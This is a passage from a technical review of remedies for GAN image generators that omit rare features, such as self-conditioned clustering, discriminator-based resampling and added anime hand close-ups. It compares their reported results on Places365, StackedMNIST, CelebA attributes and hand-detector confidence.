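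Real clusters are much more mixed. On Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of 365 scene types, the most common scene type made up on average only about 11% of a cluster. Liu and colleagues report that many clusters instead grouped photographs by objects such as people and animals, which could help recover missing objects. Still, the clusters come from the discriminator's features. If those features don't respond to distant visitors, photographs with and without these visitors will probably end up in the same clusters.

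Liu and colleagues used inversion to reconstruct 50,000 Places365 training photographs. The average LPIPS error was 0.433 for their self-conditioned GAN and 0.528 for a plain GAN, and the former reconstructed cars, buildings and indoor objects better in the examples shown. They also compared their method with PacGAN on other measures, including the FSD, which compares object areas.

| Training method | StackedMNIST modes | Places365 FID | Places365 FSD | ImageNet FSD |
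|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 133 | 14.21 | 125.4 | 129.7 |
| PacGAN, packs of two | 1,000 | 18.02 | 161.1 | 171.9 |
| Random labels | 240 | 14.20 | 112.4 | 146.3 |
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 9.56 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| True class labels | 1,000 | 8.12 | 58.2 | 115.1 |

Packing recovered every digit combination in StackedMNIST but made the mix of objects in photographs less accurate than in a plain GAN. Success on StackedMNIST therefore appears to be weak evidence that a remedy will restore missing objects. The random labels, a control that adds the same input without sorting the images, helped far less than the clusters, so most of the gain came from the clusters. On ImageNet, the clusters gave a better FSD than the true classes, perhaps because some clusters corresponded to objects that the class labels don't cover.

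These summary scores don't show whether a particular object became more common, and the generator can still omit things within a cluster, just as an ordinary GAN does within a dataset. On CIFAR-10, ten clusters gave a worse FID than a plain GAN (32.55 against 28.08), while 25 to 1,000 clusters gave a better one.

### Showing missed examples more often

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, kept the usual loss and changed how often each photograph appears in training. They still relied on the discriminator to find the photographs that need more weight. For an optimal discriminator,

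$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

so a high value marks an image that the generator produces too rarely. One reading is unreliable, so the method records $\ell$ for every photograph during training and calculates

$$s(x)=\text{mean of }\ell(x)+k\times\text{standard deviation of }\ell(x)$$

It then shows each photograph in proportion to this score, but never shows one more than 50 times as often as another.

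Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for faces, which gives the second term a large weight. A photograph that always gets a discriminator score of 0.8 has an $s$ of about 1.4, while one that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 has an $s$ of about 7, even though its average $\ell$ is zero. Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that rare features make the discriminator score fluctuate more, and found larger fluctuations for rare groups in three artificial datasets.

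Extra weight changes the distribution that the generator learns. To correct this, the method trains a second discriminator on the original proportions and uses it to discard some of the finished generator's images. Like packing, resampling raises the penalties for both bad drawings and omissions. If the share of training images with people rises from 1% to 10%, both penalties rise about tenfold, so a generator that can't learn to draw people still gets a lower penalty by omitting them.

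In one test, 99% of the digits were red and 1% were green. Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, on each generator's output and measured how badly it restored real green digits. The error was 0.838 for an ordinary GAN, 0.810 with packing, 0.812 for Inclusive GAN and 0.224 with resampling. Only the resampled generator drew green digits. With 10% green digits, the errors for all the methods were within 0.036 of one another. Inclusive GAN's failure with 1% green digits is surprising, since its loss should penalize the generator for each missing green digit. A red digit of the same shape may have counted as a close enough match.

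Lee and colleagues also counted attributes in generated celebrity faces, which few trials of remedies have done.

| Attribute | Share in the dataset's labels | Ordinary GAN | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 4.85% | 2.31% | 3.60% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.51% | 3.30% | 4.05% |
| Bald | 2.24% | 0.68% | 0.84% |
| Grey hair | 4.20% | 2.27% | 2.37% |
| Pale skin | 4.30% | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Double chin | 4.67% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
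| Moustache | 4.16% | 0.16% | 0.23% |

Resampling made every attribute more common, but it closed only half the gap for hats, about a quarter for eyeglasses and 10% or less for the rest. The true gaps may be smaller, because the classifiers that Lee and colleagues used to count attributes in generated images may have missed some. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, but one that never detected a moustache would be right on almost 96% of the real photographs. Running the same classifiers on real photographs would show how much they undercount. Across all faces, recall rose from 0.44 to 0.48, while precision fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

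### Adding 58,536 anime hands

Developers who know which features a generator draws badly can collect more examples of those features. Branwen, Arfafax, Presser and colleagues (2020), in *Anime Crop Datasets*, did this for hands in Japanese-style illustrations. They manually marked 14,394 hands in 5,382 pictures, trained a detector on them, and ran it on about 2.3 million more pictures. After cleaning and enlarging the results, they had 58,536 close-ups to add to the training data.

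In the images that prompted this work, generators mostly distorted hands rather than omitting them, drawing round blobs or hands with inconsistent numbers of visible fingers. The developers aimed to make hands common and prominent enough for a generator to learn.

People later noticed that This Anime Does Not Exist, a StyleGAN2 model trained with the close-ups, seemed to hide hands outside the frame, in long sleeves or behind characters' backs. Branwen and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could easily detect flawed hands, while many real illustrations show no hands at all, so the generator could leave them out with little penalty. This is the same explanation as for the missing churchgoers, but here it rests on an impression of the samples. *Anime Crop Datasets* points out that human artists also hide hands to avoid drawing them, so one would have to count visible hands in real and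 generated pictures to know whether the model did it more often.

No published study has trained the same model with and without the close-ups and counted the hands in its images, so the effect of the added data has not been measured. Any improvement may also not transfer fully to pictures of whole characters. A generator could learn to draw hands well in close-ups, where a missing hand would be obvious, and still hide them in pictures of whole characters.

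### Drawing the skeleton of the hand

Yang, Gandhi and Turk (2024), in *Annotated Hands for Generative Models*, added three channels showing a skeleton of the hand to the usual red, green and blue channels of each training image. One gives each finger its own brightness, another marks the position along the finger, and the third distinguishes left hands from right. The generator has to produce all six channels and the discriminator judges them together, so it can compare the visible hand with a simple diagram of its structure. Users don't need to provide annotations when they generate images.

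The experiments used 10,000 computer-generated hands and 9,931 photographs. Yang and colleagues judged the results with MediaPipe, a hand detector that outputs a confidence score.

| Model and training images | Average confidence | Images above 90% confidence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, photographs | 0.433 | 25.0% | 164.8 |
| With skeletons | 0.693 | 44.3% | 133.6 |
| StyleGAN2, computer-made hands | 0.573 | 36.1% | 55.5 |
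| With skeletons | 0.729 | 36.7% | 81.9 |
| Diffusion model, computer-made hands | 0.696 | 55.2% | 134.8 |
| With skeletons | 0.732 | 60.4% | 146.8 |

The largest gain is on photographs, but in that test MediaPipe both drew the training skeletons and scored the generated hands, so the generator may have learned to make hands that MediaPipe scores highly. The computer-made hands are a fairer test because their exact skeletons came from a 3D model, and there the share of high-confidence hands from StyleGAN2 barely changed. FID also became much worse, and Yang and colleagues suspect that training favored the hands at the expense of the backgrounds.

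Finger proportions improved for StyleGAN2 on both datasets but got worse for the diffusion model. Confidence can be low because a hand is malformed, blurred or absent, so these results measure hand quality but can't show whether omissions became rarer. Hands could also rarely be legitimately out of view in the training images, because Yang and colleagues discarded photographs in which part of the hand lay outside the frame.

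### What the user must know beforehand

| What the user must know | Remedy | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about what is missing | IMLE, general Inclusive GAN, self-conditioned GAN, resampling | A distance measure, a number of clusters or a weighting rule |
| Which group is missing | Inclusive GAN with a named group | Labels for that group |
| The exact feature | Hand close-ups, hand skeletons | A detector or detailed annotations of that feature |

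The general methods suit a developer who has not audited the generator, and they can improve groups that nobody thought to name. But a small feature is only one of many things that affect the distance, clusters or scores. Naming a group gives it more weight but worsens results somewhat elsewhere. The four versions of Inclusive GAN with named groups had higher (worse) overall FIDs, at 13.3 to 15.2, compared with 11.6 for the general version.

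Targeting a specific feature puts the most pressure on the generator to draw it, but how well this works depends on the detector used to find the feature. *Anime Crop Datasets* estimates that about one in 15 of its hand detections was a false positive, such as a flower or a foot. Hands that the detector missed were left out of the training set.

For the churches, a developer could combine an audit with the intermediate approach by using a segmentation network to select all the real photographs that contain people. Inclusive GAN could then treat these photographs as the named group, without manual labelling. The developer should use a different segmentation network to count people in the generated images, because a single network would leave the figures it can't recognise out of both the group and the count.
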